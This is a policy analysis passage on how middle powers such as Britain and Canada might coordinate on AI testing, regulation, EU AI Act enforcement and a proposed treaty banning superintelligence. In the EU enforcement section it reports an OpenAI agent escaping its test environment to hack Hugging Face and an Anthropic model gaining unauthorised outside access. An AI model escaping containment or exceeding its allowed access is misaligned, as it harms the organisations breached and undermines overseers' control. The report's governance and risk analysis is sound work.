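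Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?*, published in October 2026, argued that other middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. Britain is well qualified for this because it coordinates the testing network and has the most experienced testers of any middle power. It will also chair the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to put AI at the centre of its presidency.

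The G20 is an odd place to build a coalition without the United States and China, since both are members and it works by consensus. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham wants a G20 agreement in 2027 to keep AI under human control. He told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using Britain's G20 presidency to seek global guardrails, but argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

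Britain could first agree a position with other middle powers and then take it to the G20, but the two projects call for different proposals. To get American and Chinese signatures, Britain would have to propose something both governments will accept, probably shared testing methods or incident reporting. A coalition that intended to act without the United States and China could propose more demanding measures.

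Britain also has some of Canada's weaknesses. It has no general law on frontier AI and depends on American models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed in July that it was unclear whether, and on what terms, Britain would have access to the most advanced systems. Industrial electricity costs three times as much in Britain as in America, so Britain is less able than Canada to attract developers with cheap power. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the final declaration, which most other middle powers there supported.

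Britain is still more likely to lead a coalition whose main work is testing. Canada would take years to build an institute with comparable experience, and British testers already have working relationships with the developers. The likely leader is less obvious if the coalition's main work is setting common rules. Neither country has a law to offer as a model, and Canada's government has been at least as active as Britain's in bringing ministers together. Solomon convened like-minded ministers on AI safety on 18 September, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The two governments describe their partnership as a combination of Canadian research and British testing, and they could divide the leadership in much the same way.

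### Testing when access is voluntary

Voluntary testing can achieve a fair amount as long as developers and the US government cooperate. A company may want outsiders to find a weakness before criminals do, and it gets free work from specialists who have compared many models. The public gets a second opinion from people who don't profit from the model's sale. After the Mythos evaluation, for example, governments no longer had to rely on Anthropic's own account of what its model could do.

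An institute needs access most when a developer has the most reason to refuse it, for example because a launch is late or a test is likely to go badly. An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill may also hesitate to publish findings that embarrass the company. Nobody has shown that Britain's institute has done this, but outsiders would find it hard to tell. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

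Middle powers can do some testing without anyone's permission. They can download models whose weights are public, including the leading Chinese ones, and use commercial models like any other customer. Such tests come too late to prevent a dangerous release, and they don't cover models that a developer keeps to itself, but governments can still learn from them what they need to defend against. If ten institutes shared the work, they could cover more models and languages than Britain can alone.

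Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should prepare for a future in which early access matters less. They suggest it help build a British industry of independent testing firms, which an accreditation body could certify. They also want it to work on verification, meaning ways to check claims about an AI system or its use, and on ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They argue that Britain could be an "honest broker" in this work because its institute belongs to neither AI superpower. Verification might be the more valuable of the two for a coalition, because governments that don't trust each other are unlikely to agree to limits on AI unless they can check that others are keeping to them.

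The more direct remedy would be for Parliament to require developers to submit frontier models for testing before selling them in Britain. A company might accept this to keep its British customers, but if Washington ordered it not to share the model, it would have to defy that order or leave the British market. Most American developers would probably leave. If the European Union, Japan, Canada and South Korea imposed the same requirement, Washington and the developers would both lose much more if developers left.

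## The AI rules that twenty jurisdictions already have

Most middle powers are far from jointly requiring developers to submit frontier models for testing. In their August 2026 survey of twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found that nearly all have some rules or guidance on general-purpose AI, but that only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. The European Union is the main exception. Since August it has been able to fine the makers of the most powerful models. If its rules also change how those companies behave elsewhere, other middle powers could benefit without passing their own laws.

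### How the survey worked

The sample consists of the EU, France, Germany, Britain, Switzerland, Canada, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Schwab and colleagues chose them for regional spread and partly for the languages the team could read, so the results may not hold for middle powers in general.

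Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources and found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. A document counted if it defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or contained provisions aimed at its particular risks. The researchers then looked for four kinds of provision:

- Risk assessment: someone has to identify dangers serious enough to disrupt a whole sector or cause grave harm.
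- Evaluation: someone has to test what a model does, or check what its maker claims about it.
- Prohibitions: the document bans a use, an ability or a result, or makes somebody responsible for watching for serious incidents.
- Incident reporting: someone has to notify an authority after serious harm has occurred.

Each document section that contained such a provision became one record. The researchers coded who has the duty, what triggers it and what happens if it is ignored. They coded the document's legal status separately from the force of its wording, because a guideline with no legal force can still use "must" repeatedly. Claude models proposed the coding for most records, and a researcher checked every record against the original text.

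The researchers also recorded an absence whenever a completed search found no provision in an area. Of the 587 records, 382 are provisions and 205 are absences. Existing trackers list only provisions, so a reader can't tell whether a country has no duty to report incidents or nobody has checked. Governments that wanted common rules would need to know which is true.

The survey's main limitation is that it covers what governments have written, not what companies do about it. A Japanese expert told the team that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the Emirates, a bank that ignored the central bank's AI guidance would risk its licence, although the guidance is not formally binding. The survey therefore probably understates the force of some countries' rules. It also leaves out defence and national security, where governments often don't publish their rules. Schwab and colleagues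 took some of their categories from the EU's AI Act, which favours the EU in the results. Their study is a working paper, and a few of its totals are inconsistent.

### Many provisions, little binding law

Schwab and colleagues count sixteen jurisdictions with provisions in at least three of the four areas (fifteen in their conclusion), and eleven with provisions in all four. But only the EU, Britain, Australia, Japan and Brazil have more than one provision in every area. South Africa has none because its government withdrew a draft AI policy in April 2026.

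A country can publish a great deal about AI without constraining developers. Only 85 of the 382 provisions are binding. The EU has 26 of the binding ones and Brazil has 18, while about half of the jurisdictions have none of their own.

| Jurisdiction | Provisions | Binding provisions | Source of the binding provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 44 | 12 | Laws on online safety and crime |
| United Arab Emirates | 32 | 2 | Data protection rules in Dubai's financial free zone |
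| Japan | 25 | 0 | None |
| India | 20 | 1 | Rules for online intermediaries |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 | A general AI law and its enforcement decree |

Britain has nearly three times as many provisions as South Korea, but of the two, only South Korea has binding provisions that put duties on developers of general-purpose models. Its 2025 AI law requires companies that develop or supply AI to assess and manage risks, and the 2026 decree puts the most powerful models in a separate class. A model falls into this class only if its training took at least $10^{26}$ operations, it is among the most advanced of its time, and it could have severe effects.

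It is less clear whether South Korea also imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate models. Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU does, but in the body of the study they count Article 30 of the Korean law as a binding evaluation provision that applies to the model's developer. They don't explain the discrepancy, so the safer conclusion is that at most two of the twenty jurisdictions impose such a duty.

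Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would put demanding duties on developers, but none has passed. Brazil's has been before its legislature for more than three years. Two Chilean experts expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form. One said universities, businesses and civil society had all opposed the government's revised text, which closely followed the EU's law.

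### Weaknesses in each area

Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions on risk assessment. Nearly half of these provisions give the duty to a public authority rather than a company, but the authority usually has no right to see inside the model before its release. Fewer than a quarter require the assessor to send the assessment to a named authority. In most countries, a developer could therefore discover a grave danger and record it as the guidance recommends without telling anyone outside the company.

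Evaluation gets more attention, with 136 provisions, but only six of them are binding. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty for assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing either. Most of the provisions name a kind of test without stating what result would count as a failure. Only two documents mention uplift studies: the EU's Code of Practice and a British description of its institute's methods. A coalition seeking a common safety standard would find wide agreement that models need testing, but almost none on what a model must do to pass.

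The researchers found 127 prohibitions. Ninety ban a use of AI, such as making sexual images of children, and only 24 ban an ability. Governments find uses easier to ban because they often already have a law against the same conduct without AI, and police or regulators to enforce it. But a ban on a use can be enforced only after someone has misused the model, whereas a regulator can test for a dangerous ability before release. Only one prohibition covers help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive cyber abilities, although governments worry a great deal about both. More than half of the prohibitions mention no way to detect a breach.

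Incident reporting is the weakest area. Half the jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. A working duty needs someone to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline and a penalty for not reporting. Only three of the 27 reporting provisions include both a deadline and a penalty. Two are European, and the third applies to Brazilian courts that use generative AI. Outside the EU, no developer has a binding duty to report a serious incident. No country has a body that compares reports about different developers' models, so the same failure could occur in several models without any authority noticing.

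Most of this law and guidance applies to the people and firms that use AI rather than those that build it. Leicht doubts that middle powers can regulate American developers from abroad and wants them to concentrate on regulating use, which Schwab and colleagues observe they have largely done already. This may be sensible for fraud or biased hiring, but it does much less about a model that can attack a power grid from another country.

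### Canada's entry

Canada has provisions on risk assessment, evaluation and prohibitions, but few are binding. It has none on incident reporting. Its only definition of the technology is for generative AI, and it describes what a model produces but leaves out the model's scale, range of tasks and all the other features that Schwab and colleagues use to identify general-purpose AI.

Canada's main federal measure on generative AI is still a voluntary code from September 2023. It was meant to apply until Parliament passed an AI bill, but the bill failed. AI Governance Tracker, a site that follows Canadian policy, counted 51 signatories in March 2025, including Cohere and Mila. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the code carries little weight because major frontier developers have not signed it. The expert did not expect a general AI law, saying that the government wants to commercialise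 AI.

Solomon has introduced a privacy bill, C-36, that would regulate automated decisions and create a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. C-36 does not revive the failed AI bill, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Timeline*. Canada could improve its position most easily on incident reporting. It already has an institute that could receive reports, now called the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute, but no law requires anyone to send them.

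### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. All of them must document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Companies have heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", those that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the South Korean threshold, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception.

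The developer of such a model must:

- notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, that it is building one
- test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

Even this law doesn't require an outside tester. A developer can do all of the evaluation itself unless the AI Office decides to step in.

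The Act gives few details of how to do any of this, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter explains how to manage the risks of the most advanced models, including major accidents and loss of control. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and Cohere among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

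Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signing gives a developer only limited legal protection, because the Act presumes compliance only when a company follows an official European standard, and nobody has yet completed one for general-purpose models. A 2026 package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that had not signed it. The most detailed safety rules that any middle power has written therefore bind only the companies that accepted them. Cohere, a Canadian developer, has signed the Code and so accepted commitments in Europe that Canadian law does not require.

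### Enforcement since August 2026

The Omnibus delayed parts of the AI Act but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. Rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028 (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began are exempt from enforcement until 2027 (SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). This exemption matters little for frontier safety, because models that old are no longer among the most capable.

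The Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model for testing and order a developer to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the legal site WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The Office can also have a model withdrawn from the European market.

So far the Office has proceeded cautiously. The European Commission describes informal talks with developers as the Office's "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for the makers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that more than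 thirty companies received them. The Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, which could help the worried employees the policy advocate in Ottawa described.

A harder case emerged in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU's AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

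Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, presumably because both happened during testing and the Act is mainly about models that companies put on the European market. If the Act does not cover them, the strongest law that any middle power has would not apply to some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

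The Office is also small for the job. Agence Europe reported before enforcement began that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. The Office can hire some outside expertise, as it has with METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models and is helping with methods for assessing loss of control. Political support may be harder to secure. In late November, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, while Brussels was hoping for a global agreement on AI after the American midterm elections (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

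### Whether EU rules spread abroad

European rules sometimes change how companies behave all over the world, which is called the Brussels Effect. The standard example is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Companies had to rebuild their databases and their systems for obtaining users' consent, and after that it made little sense to maintain a weaker version for everybody else. If the AI Act worked the same way, Canadians and Kenyans would get safer models without their governments having to bargain for them.

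Schwab and colleagues report an argument by J. Christoph, published in April 2026, that European rules mostly won't change what developers do elsewhere. A developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, supplying full risk assessments and disclosures in Europe and the legal minimum elsewhere. Keeping two sets of documents is cheap because the expensive part, building the model, is already done. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where European rules might eventually require changes to the model itself, but only if the EU specifies them early enough.

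Schwab and colleagues also report that M. V. Iradukunda argued the opposite in October 2025. In Iradukunda's view, the safety measures in the Code of Practice apply to the whole model, not to the products that companies build on it. Making a separate model for each market would cost too much, so the Code becomes the worldwide minimum for every company that signs it.

The two disagree less about frontier models than it first appears, since both accept that a rule will have effect abroad if complying with it changes the model. Iradukunda's case is strong for measures taken during training. A developer that trains a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons has little reason to train another version that complies. The case is also strong for security against theft, because weights stolen from a server in Texas are the same ones Europeans use. But some safeguards, such as the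 classifier on Fable 5, are separate from the model, and a developer could in principle loosen these outside Europe. The Canadian institute also doesn't benefit from a report that OpenAI sends to the AI Office unless the Office is able and willing to share it.

Neither side's argument is much use if a developer avoids the European market or releases its best models there later than elsewhere. The Code also can't spread through companies that haven't signed it, which currently include the leading Chinese developers.

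European rules could also spread if other countries copied them into their own laws, but the survey shows little evidence of this for powerful models. Several countries have adopted the EU's category of high-risk uses, but none has adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. South Korea has the closest equivalent, but its threshold is ten times higher and it adds two further conditions, so a model could be subject to the heavier duties in the EU but not in South Korea.

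### Gaps that countries can close without a treaty

Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can improve their own laws before they agree on which AI abilities to ban. Many countries already have most of a working rule but lack one part. A country with a testing institute could attach consequences to the institute's findings. A country that asks for incident reports could add the missing deadline or penalty, and one with a ban could specify who must look for breaches. Dubai's financial free zone did something like this in 2026, when it published a certification scheme to support AI restrictions it had adopted in 2023.

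Governments can also set conditions on the AI they buy. Japan's guideline on buying generative AI, updated in June 2026, requires suppliers to provide evidence of testing before a system goes into use and again after a major update. The guideline binds only companies that want to sell to the Japanese government, but if several large economies asked for the same evidence, developers would have a good reason to produce it. Governments could agree on a checklist far more quickly than on a treaty.

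Schwab and colleagues suggest that a country with little leverage over AI developers could rely on the EU's by keeping a database of serious incidents, sorted by the types of harm in the Code of Practice, and sharing it with the AI Office. If a model caused harm in Kenya, the Office could use the evidence to question the developer about the same model in Europe, and might make the developer fix the problem for everyone. But the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda and the methods, and Kenya would be relying on a busy office whose legal responsibility is to Europeans.

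Some of the gaps are harder for a country to close alone than Schwab and colleagues imply. Canada can collect reports about incidents in Canada, but it can't spot a failure that appears once in each of ten countries unless the other nine share their reports. Common definitions need cooperation too. Of the seventeen jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI or some form of it, only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold, and the rest rely on descriptions that are difficult to align. Schwab and colleagues think that clearer shared definitions would do more to bring these regimes together than any single new law.

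## A proposed treaty against superintelligence, enforced by trade penalties

The most demanding proposal for a middle-power coalition is a draft agreement under which members would try to stop every country from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. People at Conjecture, an AI company in London, and ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, drafted it in the winter of 2025–26. Members would restrict trade with countries that didn't join, raise the penalties as those countries' research became more dangerous, and in extreme cases claim a right to use force.

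### Neither winning the race nor trusting the winner

An earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), explains why middle powers might want such a treaty. It assumes that AI will eventually automate the main bottlenecks in AI research. From then on, whoever has the best AI will also improve it fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow. The paper predicts that this will set off a race between superpowers that ends in one of three ways: one side gains permanent dominance, humans lose control of the AI, or a superpower that sees it is about to lose starts a war.

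Middle powers mostly lack the resources to win the race to superintelligence, and probably none of them could reliably stop it alone, according to the paper. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by withholding chips or the machines that make them, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. Nuclear-armed middle powers could threaten to retaliate, but the paper treats this as a very shaky deterrent because a nuclear threat is hard to escalate in small steps and the other side would not know exactly what would trigger retaliation.

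A middle power could also ally itself with one superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the superpower has to reach superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a major war and then respect its ally's sovereignty when nothing forces it to. If each of these had an independent 70 percent chance, the wager would succeed about a quarter of the time ($0.7^4 \approx 0.24$). The 70 percent is only an illustration, but it shows why a government could think well of the United States and still not want to stake its country's future on this strategy.

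The argument depends heavily on automated research giving whoever is ahead in AI a lead that nobody can close. The paper concedes that the future is much harder to predict if progress levels off before then. It argues that middle powers would still be in a weak position, because foreign companies could automate much of their economies and leave them with little diplomatic leverage. That would be a good reason for middle powers to cooperate, but it would hardly justify threatening force.

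In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, ControlAI's chief executive, Miotti (2026), argues more simply that no country, including the superpowers, has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. The agreement's proponents hope to persuade the superpowers eventually, but it lets other countries start without them.

### Red lines, trade restrictions and force

Members would first accept limits on themselves. The proposal leaves most of the technical detail to a "verification framework", and suggests using the one in a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains that draft, would ban any training run of more than $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring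 for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$.

These limits are very strict. The ban would begin at a tenth of the computing that the EU treats as a sign of systemic risk, and a hundredth of South Korea's threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, which would have made it illegal. France and Canada would presumably have to stop Mistral AI and Cohere, respectively, from training larger models. The Canadian government recently agreed to buy a stake in Cohere.

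The middle-power agreement adds a way to pressure countries that stay outside this framework. It would define red lines for AI research and attach a countermeasure to each one in advance. Members would start with trade measures, controlling exports of hardware and software useful for AI and restricting imports of AI services from non-members. The proposal cites as precedents the Chemical Weapons Convention, which already forbids members to sell certain chemicals to countries outside it, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

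If a country outside the treaty crossed further red lines, members would tighten the export controls, then move to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. For example, if an American company let AI systems run most of its research, Canada, Japan and Germany would all impose the agreed penalty for that breach at the same time. The US government would know the penalty in advance and couldn't end it by threatening Canada alone.

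The last measure is force. Members would recognise the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would let them claim a right of self-defence. Proponents admit that this departs from established custom. They argue that two nuclear powers can deter each other indefinitely because each can destroy the other, whereas a country that automated AI research could gain a permanent lead over every rival.

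The threat of attack is the least convincing part of the plan. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a group of countries can't widen that rule for everyone by agreement among themselves. An attack on an American data centre could also start the war between major powers that the plan is meant to prevent. The threat won't deter the superpowers if they don't believe it, and it may frighten voters in the member countries into rejecting the whole agreement.

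### The 20 percent thresholds

The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. Until then, countries could show they were willing to join without having to penalise anyone. The threshold is meant to be high enough to put pressure on a superpower and low enough to reach without one.

The IMF's forecasts of October 2025 put world output for 2025 at about $117 trillion at market exchange rates. The UN estimates the world's population in 2025 at about 8.23 billion. The coalition would therefore need:

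- 0.20 × $117 trillion = $23.4 trillion of output
- 0.20 × 8.23 billion = 1.65 billion people.

Twenty countries, including Canada, signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI models. Canada has about $2.3 trillion of output and 40 million people, so the other nineteen would need $21.1 trillion and 1.61 billion people between them. Each would need an average of $1.1 trillion and 85 million people, which is an economy slightly larger than Switzerland's with the population of Germany. The output is within reach because the group includes several large economies, but the population is much harder to reach because few middle powers have 85 million people.

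Some possible coalitions show which countries would have to join. The figures come from the same IMF and UN series, rounded.

| Coalition | Output | Share of world | Population | Share of world | Takes effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain | $21.4 trillion | 18.3% | 443 million | 5.4% | No |
| The same six and India | $25.6 trillion | 21.8% | 1,907 million | 23.2% | Yes |
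| The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia | $35.3 trillion | 30.1% | 762 million | 9.3% | No |
| The third group with Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil, Mexico and Kenya | $41.3 trillion | 35.2% | 1,689 million | 20.5% | Yes |

India matters more than any other country because it has nearly 18 percent of the world's people. With India, the six middle powers in the G7 would pass both tests. Without it, even 32 rich countries would have less than half the people they need and would have to recruit several large developing countries. A call signed mainly by rich or small states therefore falls far short of the entry condition, whatever their share of world output.

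India is an awkward country to depend on because it has great-power ambitions and may prefer to join the race. Large developing countries would also want to know what they would get in return for giving up cheap AI services. The thresholds don't measure what a coalition can withhold. The seven countries that would pass in the table don't include the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan, which have the most control over the chip supply.

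### Leverage from chips and markets

The coalition's broadest leverage would be its market. Members could stop buying AI services from American and Chinese companies, but their own businesses and cyber defenders would lose those tools, only months after several of these governments asked for access to Mythos.

Withholding chips or the equipment to make them puts more direct pressure on a developer. The usual example is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips. According to the World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026), even China has no domestic alternative to ASML's machines and won't have one for years. Judith Dada, writing in the Economist after the suspension of Fable 5, listed other assets middle powers could pool, including South Korea's high-bandwidth memory, Japan's chip-making equipment, and energy from Canada and Norway.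 The newsletter *The Future's Not Set*, which relays her list, describes each asset as fragile alone but says that together they might give a coalition a strong position.

Dada wanted to use this position to get access to American frontier models, whereas the proposed treaty is meant to stop the development of more powerful ones. A government that joined a coalition to get better AI would have good reason to leave if the coalition began trying to prevent its development, so advocates of a ban can't count every country that wants leverage as a possible member.

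Cutting off these supplies would also take effect at different speeds. If ASML stopped selling machines, existing factories would keep making chips, at least until their machines needed parts or servicing, and the chips already in data centres would keep running. South Korea could cause a shortage much sooner by withholding high-bandwidth memory, which goes into each new AI processor, but it would lose sales of one of its most important exports. Taiwan could do even more damage by withholding the processors themselves, but it relies on the United States for its security and is perhaps the least likely of the three to try.

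Using such leverage also encourages the other side to end its dependence. In 2019, Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, and South Korea responded by developing its own industry, according to the Bennett School at Cambridge (2026). ORF Middle East, a research institute, similarly concludes from China's experience that sustained investment can get around the bottleneck in chip-making equipment. The treaty proposal also anticipates this. A delay of a few years could still be valuable if governments used it to negotiate, but each supplier could probably cause such a delay only once.

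Retaliation is another problem. *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond* (Schenk, 2026) points out that export controls remain a national power within the EU, so every decision about ASML's exports falls on the Dutch government alone, "and so does the retaliation". It suggests moving the decision to the EU level to spread the effects of retaliation across member states. The treaty's rule that members act in unison follows the same reasoning, and moving the decision would be useful even for a coalition with milder aims.

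Washington also has some control over these supplies. Brookings notes that American export rules cover some chip-making equipment made abroad with American technology. Between 2022 and 2024, the United States and the Netherlands negotiated over restrictions on ASML's sales, but there the United States was asking the Netherlands to use its position against a third country. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay on these strategies, points out that nobody has tested how far middle powers can turn such positions into influence over the leading powers. Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined the American-led Pax Silica, which makes them less likely to use their chip supplies against the United States.

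### When a superpower might prefer to stop

The trade penalties are meant to eventually change what the superpowers want. As the coalition grew, joining would become more attractive and staying out more costly. At some point, each superpower could seriously weaken the other by joining, and the last holdouts would be isolated from everyone else.

Whether this could happen depends partly on how much the superpowers fear the technology. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model of two superpowers that each choose to race or pause. It gives a safe victory a value of 1 and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The most important variable is C, the harm from losing control of superintelligence relative to the benefit of winning. Other variables include how much the winner gains over the loser, how far ahead one side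 is, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build the technology.

If C is low, both countries race even though they know it may end badly. If C is very high, both pause. In between, each may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the country behind sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues found that a pause becomes easier when the winner's advantage is smaller and when neither side is sure that superintelligence is possible.

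Their model leaves out middle powers, but a simplified version shows what penalties could add. Suppose the two countries are level, the loser gets nothing, and a country that races while the other pauses is sure to win unless there is a catastrophe. Racing is then worth $0.85 - 0.15C$. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory later, which is worth 0.5. A country prefers the joint pause if

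$$0.5 > 0.85 - 0.15C, \quad \text{or} \quad C > 2.3.$$

Without penalties, the racing country would prefer to pause only if it considered losing control more than twice as bad as winning is good. If the coalition imposes penalties that cost the country a tenth of the value of victory, racing is worth $0.75 - 0.15C$, where C is how bad losing control is relative to how good winning is. The country then prefers to pause if C is above about 1.7. The penalties could therefore change the decision of a government that was already worried, but not of one that put C at 1, unless the coalition could make them twice as large.

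This fits the proposal's warning about timing. If the superpowers came to believe that superintelligence was close and would bring total victory, they might accept even complete economic isolation for a few years. The coalition would need to act before that, when fewer people in its own countries were convinced of the danger.

### Leicht's critique

In January 2026, Leicht gave the fullest critique of the plan in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He praised the Conjecture and ControlAI paper for being honest about what a ban would take. He argued that most people who call for red lines at the United Nations or a prohibition on superintelligence have never explained how Washington would come to comply. The paper does, but Leicht thinks its explanation shows why that won't happen.

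Leicht objects first that the strategy has no "off-ramps". A government that joined an embargo of the United States and then changed its mind would already have lost trade and goodwill. Each member would also gain a great deal by defecting, since it could make its own peace with Washington and leave the others to bear the losses. Middle powers differ so much politically that some would probably be tempted. He also describes the plan as threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. The proposal's summary mentions embargoes and self-defence but not sabotage, although an attack on a data centre could well take that form.

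His objection about American retaliation applies to milder rules too. Leicht sees no way a US government would let other countries dictate what it does on AI, and he thinks fear of retaliation makes European governments careful about which disputes they start. He argues that regulating American companies from abroad worked for data protection because officials settled the details before many politicians were paying attention. AI has become too prominent for that. Canada's quick retreat over its digital services tax supports his argument. The EU has since begun to enforce its AI rules, but so far it has mostly asked questions, and Leicht expects Washington to intervene once enforcement becomes a real burden.

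He also thinks the approach harms AI safety advocates. In the United States, critics already accuse them of wanting to import European regulation. If the paper became prominent, Americans could see it as an attempt to regulate their economy behind voters' backs. In middle powers, advocates would be asking governments with little to spare to use their leverage for the world's benefit. Leicht says some advocates have been reluctant to support European data centres or frontier models because these might add another competitor to the race, and that this reluctance makes it harder for them to advise a government that wants both.

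He wants them to work instead on how countries use AI and protect themselves from it. They could help governments prepare for criminals who use AI, keep income and power from shifting to American companies, and avoid mistakes that might start wars. He also wants them to contribute to national AI strategies, even if this makes governments less interested in safety regulation for now. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

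The point about defection is very strong and would apply even if every member sincerely feared superintelligence. The claim about reputations is harder to assess because it is more a prediction than a finding. Leicht acknowledges that the bad impression he fears had not yet spread.

Leicht's alternative also addresses a different danger. Better cyber defences help against criminals who misuse a model, but they would do little against a superintelligence that nobody controlled, and a country that had adapted well to AI would be no safer from it. Leicht knows that some advocates regard survival as every country's first national interest, but he replies that nobody has got very far in persuading governments of this. That is a good reason to doubt that the treaty will happen, but it doesn't show that the danger is overstated.

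Leicht does agree that countries in the chip supply chain have "real leverage". He fears that if the next few years go badly, they might use it in desperation to halt AI development, although he thinks doing so would be economically suicidal. The proposed treaty would have them use that leverage early, together and under rules published in advance.

### The authors' replies

Alex Amadori, who co-wrote the proposed treaty, replied online to a reader's objections. He agreed that the superpowers might accept enormous economic costs if they thought superintelligence was two to five years away, and said this was why the agreement included the right of self-defence. He would be surprised if countries could set up the agreement fast enough to avoid using any of its penalties. If things went badly, he hoped economic measures would slow the superpowers and give the middle powers time to prepare a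 military deterrent.

The reader also argued that the United States could pressure members one by one until some of them left. Amadori called this a good point that there had not been time to address in the first version, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defected. This might work against a small country, but the coalition would have to punish one of its own members while already in a trade conflict with a superpower. Governments might also be less willing to join an agreement they couldn't safely leave.

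Amadori's better answer is that governments would have to be deeply convinced of the danger, because shallower motives "could be easy to break". He thinks a country would be hard to bribe if its leaders believed that American domination was the best they could expect from superintelligence. This is probably true, but few governments have said they believe this. When told that most Canadians aren't thinking about the subject, he replied that awareness campaigns could change this, and that most people don't know AI companies are trying to build superintelligence.

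In *The Three Filters*, a later essay, Amadori accepts that international coordination is very difficult but still supports this approach because he thinks the other options are worse. He argues that competition would ruin them. Developers in a race will make AI only safe enough to use, and governments will take over any project that gets close to superintelligence, however responsible its founders are. In his view, the pressure would end only if everyone knew that nobody was building superintelligence.

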